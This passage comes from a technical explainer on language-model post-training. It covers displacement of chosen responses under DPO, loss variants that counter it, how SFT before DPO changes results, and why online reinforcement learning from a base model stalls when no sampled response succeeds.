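| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 |

The lost probability often went to a harmless variant, such as "Yes" with a space in front. But training OLMo to prefer "No" to "Never" raised the probability of "Yes". Razin and colleagues call displacement benign when the text that gains probability is as good as the chosen response, and catastrophic when it is much worse.

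A model turns the prompt into a list of numbers, called the hidden vector, and calculates each token's logit as the inner product of that vector with the token's own vector. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the hidden vector in the direction of "No" minus "Never". Because the two words have similar meanings, much of what their vectors share cancels out, and the remaining direction may have little in common with the vector for "No".

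Suppose the vectors are (−1, 0) for "No", (−1.5, 1) for "Never" and (1, 0) for "Yes". "No" minus "Never" is then (0.5, −1). Moving the hidden vector by that amount changes the logits by −0.5 for "No", −1.75 for "Never" and +0.5 for "Yes". If the three words start with probabilities of 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05, they end at about 0.84, 0.03 and 0.13. "No" becomes more likely relative to "Never", as the loss requires, but its own probability falls slightly and "Yes" gains the most.

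This example leaves out the changes to the tokens' own vectors, which raise the probability of "No" and can outweigh the effect. Razin and colleagues prove that a single chosen token cannot lose probability if the hidden vector stays fixed. Displacement in their single-token experiments therefore depends on training the layers that produce the hidden vector.

For longer responses, they measure similarity with the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

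$$\mathrm{CHES}(y_w, y_l) = H_w \cdot H_l - \|H_w\|^2$$

$H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of the hidden vectors at all positions in the chosen and rejected responses. The formula has the same form as the gradient condition with its sign reversed, so a high score predicts that the chosen response will become less likely. The researchers tested this by running DPO on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs, with scores ranging from low to high across the groups. Training on the lowest-scoring pairs made the chosen responses more likely, while training on the highest-scoring pairs made them much less likely. In high-scoring pairs, the rejected response was often longer.

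Training a model to refuse unsafe requests can make it refuse fewer of them. Razin and colleagues had Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct write two responses to each of a set of unsafe prompts, and labelled refusals as better than compliance. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so the models were trained to prefer one refusal to another. After DPO, Llama's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% and Gemma's from 80.5% to 54.8%. When the researchers trained on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, refusal rates rose.

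A base model could have a similar problem when most of the pairs it generates contain two failures to answer, because training it to prefer one failure to the other could shift probability toward unintended responses. The refusal experiment used instruction-tuned models, so this is only an analogy.

### Losses that protect the chosen response

One remedy is to penalise any fall in the chosen response's probability. Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues did this in 2024 with DPO-Positive, whose loss for one pair is

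$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\Big(\beta\Delta - \beta\lambda\,\max\big(0,\ \log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x) - \log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\big)\Big)$$

The penalty is zero as long as the chosen response is at least as likely as under the reference model. In the earlier example, the chosen response had lost 5 nats of log-probability. With $\lambda = 5$ the penalty is 2.5, which turns the margin of 2.0 into −0.5 and raises the loss from 0.13 to 0.97, so the model can no longer lower its loss by making both responses less likely in this way.

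Pal and colleagues attributed displacement to pairs that differ in only a few words. Razin and colleagues tested this by sorting pairs by edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one response into the other, and found that it did not predict which pairs caused displacement. They also tried a simpler protection, an SFT term that keeps raising the likelihood of the chosen response. It prevented the fall in refusals, but filtering the pairs raised refusal rates further. Protecting the chosen responses may not protect other tasks. Yuan's loss also contained an SFT term, yet accuracy on label routing fell by 30 points.

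*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) changes how the loss measures distance from the reference model. The paper starts from the KL penalty, to which a response contributes in proportion to $t\log t$ if training multiplies its probability by $t$. This function is lowest at $t = 1/e$, about 0.37, rather than at $t = 1$, where the probability is unchanged. This causes no trouble over all possible responses, because a fall in one probability forces a rise elsewhere, but DPO trains on only two responses to most prompts.

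Pipano and colleagues prove that the DPO loss also follows from an objective that penalises changes only to the probabilities of responses in the dataset. If some response outside the dataset is at least as good as those in it, the best policy under that objective gives every response in the dataset, including the chosen ones, at most 37% of its original probability.

Their alternative, SquaredPO, replaces $t\log t$ with $\tfrac{1}{2}(\log t)^2$, which is lowest at $t = 1$. The margin becomes

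$$m = \beta\left[\frac{\log t_w}{t_w} - \frac{\log t_l}{t_l}\right]$$

where $t_w$ and $t_l$ are the factors by which the two probabilities have changed. Suppose beta is 0.1 and the model reaches a margin of 2 only by lowering the rejected response. DPO requires a fall of 20 nats, while SquaredPO requires about 2.2. The loss becomes small much sooner, so there is less pressure to keep pushing the rejected response down.

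Pipano and colleagues used SquaredPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct for four epochs on preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. They report less displacement than with DPO and greater resistance to over-optimisation, where further training makes the output worse. On AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench, they claim only that SquaredPO is competitive, so reducing displacement evidently did not raise benchmark scores much in that setting.

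Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, report larger benefits from a different change. They penalise any change in the combined probability of the two responses, so that what the rejected response loses tends to go to the chosen one:

$$\mathcal{R} = \lambda\left(\log\frac{\bar\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) + \bar\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\bar\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x) + \bar\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)^2$$

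Here $\bar\pi(y \mid x) = \pi(y \mid x)^{1/|y|}$ is the length-normalised probability. If both responses in the earlier example have 100 tokens, the sum falls from 0.388 to 0.331 and the penalty is $0.026\lambda$. The penalty also applies when the sum rises, whereas an SFT term always pushes up the probability of the chosen response.

With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Im and colleagues report relative gains of more than 20% on AlpacaEval 2 and more than 9% on general benchmarks. A 9% relative gain on a score of 50 would be 4.5 points. The method also changes DPO's length normalisation, so the gains may not come entirely from reduced displacement.

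Filtering out similar pairs may discard useful information. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, introduce ComPO, which uses these pairs without minimising a preference loss on them. The method makes small random changes to the model's weights, checks whether each change makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely, and combines the results into an update. The paper reports better length-controlled win rates than existing methods on several model families. However, ComPO refines a model that has already undergone alignment, so these results give little guidance on how to train a base model from scratch.

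### Does displacement do any harm?

Training on a pair often doesn't make the good answer less likely. Razin and colleagues note that DPO has improved instruction-following and benchmark performance in many models, so displacement, the fall in the good answer's probability, may not need correcting in general training. They found clear harm when the response that became more likely was the opposite of the intended one.

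A long response can also lose most of its probability without much change in the model's behaviour. Im and colleagues measured the change in each token's log-probability after DPO on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Most tokens changed by less than 2.5 nats, but the largest drop in a response was typically about 10 nats. A single drop of that size makes the whole response about 22,000 times less likely, even if the model would now just use a different word at that point.

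Ren and Sutherland's runs are less reassuring because rephrased versions of the chosen responses lost probability faster than the originals. The rephrased versions should have become more likely if probability had moved from the originals to other good wordings. A few rephrasings cannot cover every good answer, but probability did not simply move to close paraphrases.

Even so, squeezing need not lower accuracy. In the softmax step described earlier, all tokens except the rejected one keep their order, so the most likely token stays the most likely unless it was the rejected one. On a multiple-choice question scored by option probabilities, squeezing alone would raise the probability of the option that was already most likely, whether right or wrong. This could help explain why base Mistral's MMLU score barely changed in most DPO runs. The changes to hidden vectors that Razin and colleagues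 describe can reorder the options, as when "Yes" becomes more likely relative to "No", so they are a more plausible cause of wrong answers.

A fall in the chosen response's likelihood is weak evidence of damage by itself. Geng and colleagues saw it alongside lower benchmark scores in their experiments, but Im and colleagues note that it also happens when DPO training succeeds.

### Are weak base models more exposed?

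Most public preference data come from instruction-tuned models, so it is reasonable to expect a base model to give both responses in a pair a low probability. The argument is that lowering the probability of an already unlikely rejected response causes more squeezing, in which probability moves to the outputs the model already tends to produce.

A toy experiment in *3D-Properties* (Yan, Miao and colleagues, 2025) supports part of this. The researchers trained a small network that chose among ten responses to four prompts. Four responses appeared in training as chosen, four as rejected and two not at all. When the chosen and rejected responses each started with a probability of 0.12, DPO raised the probability of the best response to about 0.6 at its peak, and little probability moved to the unseen responses. The researchers also tried starting values of 0.02 to represent off-policy responses,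 and report that the side effects were mildest when both chosen and rejected responses started at 0.12.

Yan and colleagues explain this by differentiating the loss with respect to the two probabilities. As the rejected response's probability approaches zero, its gradient grows without limit while the chosen response's gradient vanishes. Part of this contrast comes from using probabilities as the variables. With respect to log-probabilities, the two gradients always have the same magnitude, $\beta\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$, and shrink together. The toy result still holds, but the derivation doesn't prove that the chosen response's gradient vanishes first in a language model.

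The premise also covers only one of the two conditions for strong squeezing. The other is a sharply peaked distribution, which a base model may lack because it may be less certain than an instruction-tuned one about how to begin an answer. In the earlier example, the habitual token had a probability of 0.90, and the step lowered the correct token from 0.06 to 0.028. If the habitual token has only 0.30, with the rejected token still at 0.01 and the remaining 0.63 spread evenly over 63 other tokens, the same step lowers the correct token only to 0.057.

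The closest available comparison goes against the expected link. Ren and Sutherland ran DPO on HH-RLHF after zero, one and ten epochs of SFT on the chosen responses, using the same learning rate each time. The more SFT a model had received, the faster its probabilities fell during DPO. They argue that long SFT makes the model's predictions more peaked and the rejected responses less likely, which meets both conditions for squeezing. In their SFT runs, the rejected responses became slightly more likely at first and less likely later, so short SFT may have a different effect from long SFT.

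This comparison doesn't show that base models are safer. SFT had already raised the likelihood of the chosen responses, so it had further to fall, and the researchers measured likelihoods rather than benchmark accuracy. Razin and colleagues report similar displacement in their one-word experiments when they start from base models. Displacement can therefore occur without SFT, but neither study shows that skipping SFT makes it worse.

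The claim that a base model's low probabilities make squeezing worse is therefore an inference, and the most direct evidence is against it. But the same amount of squeezing can still do more harm to a base model, depending on which continuation gains probability. After "What is the capital of France?", an instruction-tuned model's most likely continuation is probably an answer, so making it more likely does little harm. A base model's most likely continuation might instead be "What is the capital of Germany?", and squeezing would make that even more likely, although the model may have learned the answer just as well.

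## Why does a little supervised fine-tuning first change the result?

SFT on questions and answers makes an answer the most likely continuation of a question, so later training has a useful behaviour to strengthen. It also changes the reference model, which is normally a frozen copy of the model after SFT. Either change could explain why DPO works better after SFT.

### When the reference model rarely uses the required style

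The policy that maximises the RLHF objective multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by a factor that grows with the reward. Suppose a model can respond to a mathematics problem with a step-by-step solution or a bare answer, and that every step-by-step solution earns $r$ more reward than every bare answer. If the reference model writes out the steps with probability $p$, the best policy does so with probability $p'$, where

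$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\, e^{r/\beta}$$

With a beta of 0.1 and a reward difference of 0.5, which corresponds to a judge who prefers the steps 62% of the time, the last factor is $e^5$, or about 148. The result depends heavily on the reference model:

| Reference model writes out the steps | Best policy writes out the steps |
|---|---|
| 0.1% of the time | 13% of the time |
| 1% | 60% |
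| 10% | 94% |
| 50% | 99% |

The preference is equally strong in every row. In the first row, the penalty for moving away from the reference model outweighs this preference, and the best policy still gives a bare answer 87% of the time. The largest improvement comes from making a very rare style slightly more common, which would explain why a small amount of SFT can be enough.

However, this calculation describes the ideal end point of training, and DPO may stop well short of it. For a single pair, the reference model affects only the weight of DPO's update. It changes how quickly the updates shrink but not their direction, so DPO doesn't pull the policy back towards the reference. A base model might therefore fail because of where it starts, or because the pairs don't teach the required style, even if the reference model does little to restrain it.

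### The data-budget experiments

*Balancing the Budget*, a 2025 study from the Georgia Institute of Technology, is the main evidence that a little SFT helps DPO. The researchers ran more than 1,000 fine-tuning experiments to learn how to divide a fixed number of training examples between SFT and preference training. They used Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion.

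Each model trained on one task at a time:

- summarising Reddit posts, where GPT-4o compared the result with a reference summary
- giving helpful responses, which GPT-4o also compared with reference responses
- following precise instructions, with IFEval as the test
- solving grade-school mathematics problems, with GSM8K as the test.

The budgets ranged from 100 to 20,000 examples, and one SFT example counted the same as one preference pair. SFT received 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or none of the budget. Every run used LoRA and went through the data twice.

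With fewer than 1,000 examples, SFT alone gave the best results. With more, results were usually better when a larger share of the examples were preference pairs. On summarisation, helpfulness and mathematics, for example, 5,000 examples with a quarter used for SFT did about as well as 20,000 with three-quarters used for SFT.

This trend did not hold when the SFT share was zero. Running DPO directly on the base model gave the smaller Llama models little or no improvement on any task. As the number of preference pairs grew, the eight-billion-parameter model improved at summarisation and instruction-following, but only modestly at mathematics. SFT improved all three sizes steadily. The researchers call DPO's failure to make progress from a base model the cold-start problem.

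The researchers then gave Llama 3.1 8B a budget of 10,000 training examples and set the SFT share at 10%, 1% or zero. Even a small share greatly improved performance in mathematics, while instruction-following improved more gradually. The paper reports that giving less than 10% of the budget to SFT improves results on tests such as GSM8K by 15% to 20%.

The cold-start problem here is mostly a lack of progress rather than a loss of accuracy. The experiments show that DPO without SFT wastes much of its data, but not that it damages the model.

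### What the mathematics responses looked like

To investigate the cause, the researchers read responses to 50 random GSM8K questions from several versions of the eight-billion-parameter Llama. They checked whether each response had the correct answer, contained any step-by-step reasoning, and followed the exact format in the instructions. They didn't check whether the steps were correct.

The base model often gave only a word or phrase, although the instructions asked for numbered steps. DPO with 10,000 pairs produced some step-by-step reasoning, but it didn't teach the exact format or improve accuracy much. Replacing 1,000 of the pairs with SFT examples fixed the format and raised accuracy substantially.

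One of the published examples asks for the price of a pair of boots. Two pairs of heels cost $5 less than the boots, one pair costs $33 and the other costs twice as much. The heels therefore cost $99 and the boots $104. The four versions responded as follows:

| Training | Response to the boots question | Average length over 50 questions, in characters |
|---|---|---|
| None | $200, with no working | 289 |
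| 1,000 SFT examples | Correct format, but subtracted $5 and got $94 | 426 |
| 10,000 preference pairs | Eight numbered lines, the last five identical, and no answer | 568 |
| 1,000 SFT examples, then 9,000 pairs | Correct format and correct answer, $104 | 446 |

The training responses averaged 457 characters. Both versions with SFT came close to that length, while DPO alone exceeded it by about a quarter. The extra text often rambled, as in the boots example, so DPO had evidently taught the model to write more but not how to finish a response.

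The researchers suggest that step-by-step solutions differ too much from the base model's usual output, and that DPO penalises such a large departure. On this view, SFT provides a reference model that already writes in this style, so DPO can improve the solutions without moving far from that model.

The responses clearly show the gap in style, but they also fit another explanation, that the mathematics pairs may have taught the base model little about the format, however weak the penalty was. A Llama 3.1 8B model already trained on 1,000 SFT examples wrote all the solutions in those pairs, and GPT-4o scored them on both correctness and format. Since that model had learned the format, both solutions in most pairs probably followed it, and what two responses share largely cancels in the DPO loss.

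### Tests with KTO and different values of beta

If the penalty were the main obstacle, lowering beta should have helped the base model a lot. When the researchers tried lower values with 1,000 and 10,000 pairs, mathematics scores improved only slightly. The penalty therefore probably contributes to the cold-start problem, but it doesn't seem to explain most of it.

This isn't a perfect test, because beta also scales the gradient. Kruzhilov's experiments showed that a very low beta can leave a model almost unchanged. Varying beta and the learning rate together would be a clearer test.

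The researchers also repeated the experiment with KTO, which learns from individual responses labelled good or bad instead of comparing two at a time. Like DPO, KTO gained from a small SFT share, and the effect was again larger in mathematics, so the problem is not specific to DPO's pairwise loss. However, KTO also measures responses against a reference model, and because it makes good responses more likely and bad ones less likely, habits that both share may still receive little net training, so the result is compatible with either explanation.

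The SFT stage had other advantages that the comparison doesn't separate from its effect on the reference model. Its peak learning rate was ten times DPO's. Both stages used the same batch size and number of epochs, so 1,000 SFT examples took 125 steps and 10,000 DPO pairs took 1,250. With the higher learning rate offsetting the fewer steps, SFT could move the model by roughly the same total amount as DPO. A higher learning rate might also have helped DPO on the base model.

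The SFT data were also closer to the test than the preference pairs were. The SFT questions came from GSM8K's own training set, and the solutions came from GPT-4o, with final answers the researchers had checked. The preference pairs used questions from a different dataset and solutions from the much smaller Llama model. The researchers also trained and tested all the models with a chat template and no worked examples, which can make a base model look weaker than it is.

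A useful control would be to fine-tune the base model on 1,000 SFT examples from another task, such as summarisation, before training it on the mathematics pairs. If that helped as much as mathematical SFT, the benefit would come mainly from learning the template and how to respond to a request. If it helped much less, the step-by-step format or the mathematical content would matter more.

### Would a weaker penalty do instead?

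The reference model has benefits as well as costs. In *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) varied beta for two seven-billion-parameter models that had already gone through SFT. They trained both on UltraFeedback, then measured the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 and the ranking accuracy, which is how often a model gives the chosen response the higher probability. All figures are in per cent.

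| Beta | Mistral: win rate | Mistral: ranking accuracy | Tülu 2: win rate | Tülu 2: ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.6 | 43.5 | 8.5 | 43.9 |
| 0.1 | 14.0 | 49.5 | 9.4 | 46.2 |
| 0.05 | 13.3 | 51.3 | 10.0 | 48.3 |
| 0.02 | 16.1 | 54.4 | 10.5 | 53.6 |
| 0.01 | 16.3 | 60.5 | 7.9 | 60.5 |
| 0.005 | 12.4 | 70.4 | degenerate output | 68.0 |

Reducing beta from the usual 0.1 improved both models up to a point. Below that point, the models gave worse responses even though they ranked the pairs more accurately. The best value differed between the two models. At 0.01, Mistral had its highest win rate, while Tülu 2 fell below its score before DPO.

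DPO can also make a model less likely to end its responses, which may matter especially for base models. It lowered the probability of the end-of-sequence token by a factor of more than 10,000 on average, and the drop was larger with a smaller beta. When Liu and colleagues removed the reference model, a model could learn to write responses twice as long. A base model that is already poor at stopping would need only a small further drop before its responses became endless. This is an inference from models with SFT, but it fits the long, repetitive solutions that the eight-billion-parameter Llama wrote after DPO alone.

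Loosening the penalty is a poor substitute for SFT. It lets the policy move away from a bad reference model, but it also removes some of the protection against degenerate output. SFT improves the reference model itself, so the penalty can stay in place.

The reference model must also suit the model being trained. Liu and colleagues replaced the usual reference with two stronger models and found that a stronger reference improved the results only when it was similar to the model being trained. An SFT version of the same base model meets that condition almost automatically.

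### When the reference model prefers the wrong response

DPO rarely corrects pairs that the reference model ranks the wrong way round, as Chen and colleagues found. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*, describe one reason, which they call premature satisfaction. Let $\Delta_\theta$ be the policy's log-probability for the chosen response minus its log-probability for the rejected one, and let $\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ be the same difference under the reference model. DPO gives a pair the weight

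$$w = \sigma\big(-\beta(\Delta_\theta - \Delta_{\mathrm{ref}})\big)$$

If the reference model gives the rejected response a higher probability than the chosen one, $\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is negative. The weight then falls as soon as the policy improves on the reference model, even if the policy still gives the rejected response the higher probability.

In the paper's example, beta is 1, the reference difference is −3 and the policy difference is −1. The policy still favours the rejected response, but the weight has already dropped from 0.5 to 0.12. Without a reference model, the weight would be 0.73.

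Yuan and colleagues propose HyPO, which replaces $\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ with zero whenever it is negative. The policy then keeps receiving a strong signal until the policy itself prefers the chosen response. Starting from the same SFT version of Llama 3 8B, the basic form of HyPO scored 28.8% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 24.3% for DPO. Ranking accuracy was 60.4% with HyPO and 55.9% with DPO. HyPO assumes that the labels are reliable, so when a label is wrong and the reference model is right, it pushes the policy toward the worse response harder than DPO does.

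The base version of Llama 3 8B ranked the rejected response above the chosen one in UltraFeedback pairs more often than an SFT version or a version with further preference training did. SFT can therefore bring a model's rankings closer to the dataset's labels, but even the model with preference training ranked about 45% of pairs incorrectly.

Premature satisfaction is unlikely to explain most of the benefit of a small SFT stage, because the problem remains common after much more training, and Chen and colleagues found that fine-tuning on the chosen responses didn't significantly improve ranking accuracy. A small SFT stage can make a model far more likely to answer in the required form while leaving it poor at ranking two such answers. All the HyPO training runs started from models that already followed instructions, so it is unclear how much HyPO would help a base model.

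### How much SFT is enough?

The results in *Balancing the Budget* suggest that a model needs only enough SFT to learn the required style, but more SFT can keep helping on a difficult specialist task. *From SFT to RL* trained Qwen3-4B to find security flaws in code and compared starting points with one to five epochs of SFT. The main score was the share of cases in which the model both identified a flaw and recognised that a repaired version of the code no longer had it.

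Starting DPO after five epochs of SFT rather than one raised the score by 34.9% in relative terms. The gain was 14.5% for ORPO, which includes an SFT term in its preference loss and needs no reference model. ORPO did better than DPO after one epoch of SFT, but DPO overtook it with more SFT. DPO may gain more because it relies on earlier SFT for training that ORPO partly supplies through its own SFT term.

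SFT produced most of the improvement in the full sequence. The model scored 7.5% without any training, 15.0% after SFT and 16.9% after SFT and DPO. It could already respond to prompts before SFT, so the extra epochs mainly taught it the task rather than basic instruction-following. The preference pairs came from the SFT model's own responses, so a model with more SFT may have produced more useful pairs, in addition to being a better starting point for DPO.

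Too much SFT can also cause problems. In Ren and Sutherland's experiments, probabilities fell faster during DPO after long SFT, consistent with a stronger squeezing effect. The vulnerability study found no such drawback for DPO within five epochs of SFT. But for online reinforcement learning, where the model learns from responses it writes during training, the final score was 9.1% lower after five epochs of SFT than after three. The researchers attribute this to less varied responses, which left the model with fewer correct attempts to learn from. DPO on a fixed set of pairs depends less on that variety.

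### The kind of SFT

Two models fine-tuned on the same demonstrations can be unequally prepared for the next stage of training. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning*, show this for reinforcement learning using a method called PEAR. Ordinary SFT gives every token in a demonstration the same weight, whereas PEAR gives less weight to a token if the model being trained would be unlikely to continue from it as the demonstration does.

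For token $t$ in a response of $T$ tokens, the weight is

$$G_t = \gamma^{T-t}\prod_{j=t+1}^{T}\frac{\pi_\theta(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})}{\pi_{\mathrm{data}}(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})}$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{data}}$ is the model that wrote the demonstration, $y_{<j}$ is the response before token $j$, and $\gamma$ is slightly below 1. Suppose two tokens remain, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 under $\pi_{\mathrm{data}}$ but 0.3 and 0.2 under $\pi_\theta$. The product of the ratios is 0.06/0.72, or about 0.08, so the current token would get little weight. But PEAR limits each factor to between about 0.92 and 1.35, so a weight this low requires about 30 unlikely tokens.

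The idea is to spend less effort on openings that the model can't complete. In reinforcement learning the model has to continue its own text, so a demonstrated opening is of little use if the model then departs from the demonstration.

Two copies of Qwen3-0.6B-Base were trained on instruction-following demonstrations, one with ordinary SFT and one with PEAR, and then given the same reinforcement learning. The ordinary SFT version scored 37.3% on IFEval and the PEAR version scored 57.7%. On IFBench, another instruction-following test, they scored 16.7% and 29.6%. Both versions started from the same base model, so these gaps of about 20 and 13 points came from the way SFT weighted its data.

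Among the SFT methods that Zhang and colleagues tried on Qwen3-1.7B-Base with logic puzzles, the one with the best score before reinforcement learning had the worst score after it. In the vulnerability study, by contrast, better SFT models also gave better results after DPO. These findings are compatible because DPO in the vulnerability study used fixed pairs, while the logic-puzzle models learned from their own new responses. Nobody has shown that PEAR improves later DPO. A comparison of SFT methods before DPO should report scores after both stages.

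### When another SFT stage is unnecessary or harmful

DPO can produce good results without a new SFT stage when the starting model already follows instructions. Yuan and colleagues applied DPO directly to the official instruct versions of Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B, and also to the base versions after SFT on UltraChat. For Mistral, the length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 scores after DPO were 35.1% for the instruct version and 22.6% for the base version with SFT. For Llama 3, they were 40.9% and 24.3%. These differences don't isolate the effect of SFT, because the instruct models had much more training beforehand and their DPO used a different version of the preference data.

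Extra SFT can even remove useful behaviour, as happened with *CantoneseLLM v2*. Its developers began with base versions of Qwen3 and trained them further on 784 million tokens, mainly of text in Cantonese or related to Hong Kong. They then added instruction-following without any training, by calculating the difference between the weights of an official chat model and its base model and adding it to their own:

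$$\theta_{\mathrm{merged}} = \theta_{\mathrm{Cantonese}} + (\theta_{\mathrm{chat}} - \theta_{\mathrm{base}})$$

The merged models could follow instructions and write out their reasoning. The developers used SFT to teach other skills, such as translation and judging the quality of text. They had no reasoning examples written in Cantonese, so they relied on a limited number of machine translations. After SFT, the eight-billion-parameter model left out its reasoning in most responses, and the 30-billion-parameter model wrote only about a tenth as much reasoning as before. Benchmark scores also fell.

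DPO repaired only part of this damage. The developers recovered more with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers and the use of Cantonese. The larger model finished at 73.2% on a Hong Kong benchmark, still 1.2 points below the merged version's score before SFT.

SFT replaced a good format with a worse one because the new examples were poorer than what the model could already write. This was less of a risk for the base Llama in the data-budget study because it usually gave only a final answer to mathematics problems, and that answer was often wrong.

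## What goes wrong when the model must write the answers that are scored?

A fixed set of preference pairs can contain good answers that the model would never have written. In online training, the model learns from its own responses, so a good answer has to appear among them before training can make it more common. A base model that rarely answers in a usable form may have almost nothing to learn from.

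### How online training works

One round of online training has five steps:

1. The policy writes one or more responses to each prompt in a batch.
2. A reward model or a checking program scores each response.
3. The training algorithm subtracts the score it expected from the actual score. This difference is the advantage.
4. An update makes the tokens of responses with a positive advantage more likely and those of responses with a negative advantage less likely.
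5. The updated policy writes new responses, and the next round begins.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Ouyang and colleagues used for InstructGPT, estimates the expected score with a second network trained alongside the policy. It also limits how far one update can change the probability of a token. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) replaces the second network's estimate with the average score of several responses sampled for the same prompt. Kmainasi, Kutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision for Explainable Detection*, note that PPO's second network roughly doubles training memory.

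Most of the experiments below score responses with a checker, which is a program such as a unit test. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, treats this as a separate kind of training from preference tuning, because the checker replaces a learned judge. A checker gives an absolute verdict and covers only what a program can test, while human preferences are relative and partly a matter of taste. But both kinds of training have the same sampling problem, because the policy has to write at least one response that deserves a better score than the others.

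### Why equal scores teach nothing

Suppose the policy writes a group of $G$ responses to one prompt, with rewards $R_1$ to $R_G$. GRPO gives response $j$ the advantage

$$A_j = \frac{R_j - \bar R}{s + \delta}$$

where $\bar R$ is the group's average reward, $s$ is the standard deviation of its rewards and $\delta$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If all eight responses in a group fail, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. The rewards then give the policy no push in any direction. The same happens when all eight succeed.

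If one response scores 1 and the other seven score 0, the average is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.354. The successful response gets an advantage of 2.47 and each failed one gets −0.35, so the policy can learn from this group.

When each response succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that a group contains a success is $1-(1-p)^G$:

| Chance that one response succeeds | Groups of 8 with a success | Groups of 64 with a success |
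|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 6.2% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 47% |
| 5% | 34% | 96% |
| 30% | 94% | almost 100% |

In a training step with 16 prompts and eight responses to each, a model with a 1% success rate gets about one useful group, and a model with a 30% rate gets about 15. Larger groups help, but they take more computation, and at a success rate of 0.1% even 64 responses rarely include a correct one. A short SFT stage that raises the rate from 1% to 30% gives every later step far more useful groups. SFT also provides a better reference model, which is a separate benefit.

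Real success rates differ between prompts, which makes useful groups rarer still. If a model averages 1% because it solves 2% of the prompts half the time and never solves the rest, only about 2% of groups of eight contain a success. Training then has to start from those few prompts, and it improves the model on the others only if what it learns carries over.

A strict format rule can turn a moderate success rate into a tiny one. Suppose a base model reaches the right answer 10% of the time and uses the required form 5% of the time, independently. If the checker requires both, 0.5% of responses succeed, and 3.9% of groups of eight contain at least one success. If the checker accepts the answer in any form, 57% of groups do. The model's arithmetic is the same in both cases, but the strict checker rejects most of the correct answers, so training doesn't count them as successes.

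### Base models start from different places

Base models differ a good deal in how often they succeed before any further training. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) applied reinforcement learning directly to ten of them, including Llama 3 8B, Mistral models with 7 and 24 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 32 billion. Training dynamics varied between models. The Qwen2.5 base models could already follow instructions well and check their own work to some extent.

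Most attempts to repeat the success of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned to reason by reinforcement learning from a base model, had used Qwen2.5. *SimpleRL-Zoo* warns that these models may not be representative. They already follow instructions as base models, so their success is weak evidence that base models without that ability would also succeed. But the paper also reports that the "aha moment", when a model starts to reconsider its own reasoning, appeared in small models outside the Qwen family, so learning directly from a base model is not unique to Qwen.

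### A base model that never got started

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) tested whether reinforcement learning could start without SFT. They used PPO to train the base version of Llama-3.2-Vision-11B on text-only GeneralPoints, a card game in which the model must combine the numbers on four cards into a formula that equals 24. With an ace, a 3, a 6 and a king that counts as 10, one solution is 10 × 3 − 6 × 1.

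The response has to be in JSON, with separate entries for the cards, their numbers and the formula. The model gets up to five attempts, and a program reports after each one whether the formula is right. The rewards are:

| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| A legal formula that equals 24 | 5 |
| A legal formula that uses each card once but gives another total | −1 |
| No success within the permitted attempts | −1 |
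| A formula with numbers that are not on the cards | −2 |
| Any other illegal formula | −3 |

Every run without SFT failed to improve. The task called for three short JSON entries, but the base model tended to write long, rambling, unstructured responses. The program could not extract a formula from them or work out a meaningful reward.

PPO can have much the same problem, even though it doesn't compare responses within a group. If nearly every response earns −3, the second network soon learns to predict −3, and the advantages shrink towards zero. This is an inference from the algorithm, since Chu and colleagues published the training curves and a failed response but not the advantages.

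The model did not improve in these runs, and the researchers report no fall below its starting score. They didn't score the base model's responses with a more lenient program, so it is unclear how much arithmetic it could do. They say their result doesn't contradict DeepSeek's, because the two teams started from different models.

The same Llama model did learn from reinforcement learning when it was given SFT first. Chu and colleagues trained it with face cards worth 10 and tested it with jacks, queens and kings worth 11, 12 and 13. Reinforcement learning raised the success rate under the new rule from 11.5% to 15.0%, while using the same amount of computation for more SFT instead lowered it to 3.4%. In a separate navigation task, reinforcement learning could not restore performance under a new rule when it started from a heavily overfitted SFT model, so a longer SFT stage isn't always safer.

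### A base model whose reward fell

Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) report a training run that got worse in *PEARL*. They used GRPO to teach language models to turn written problems, in areas such as logistics, into mathematical optimisation models and code that solves them. The language model can run its code, read the error messages and revise its work over up to eight turns.

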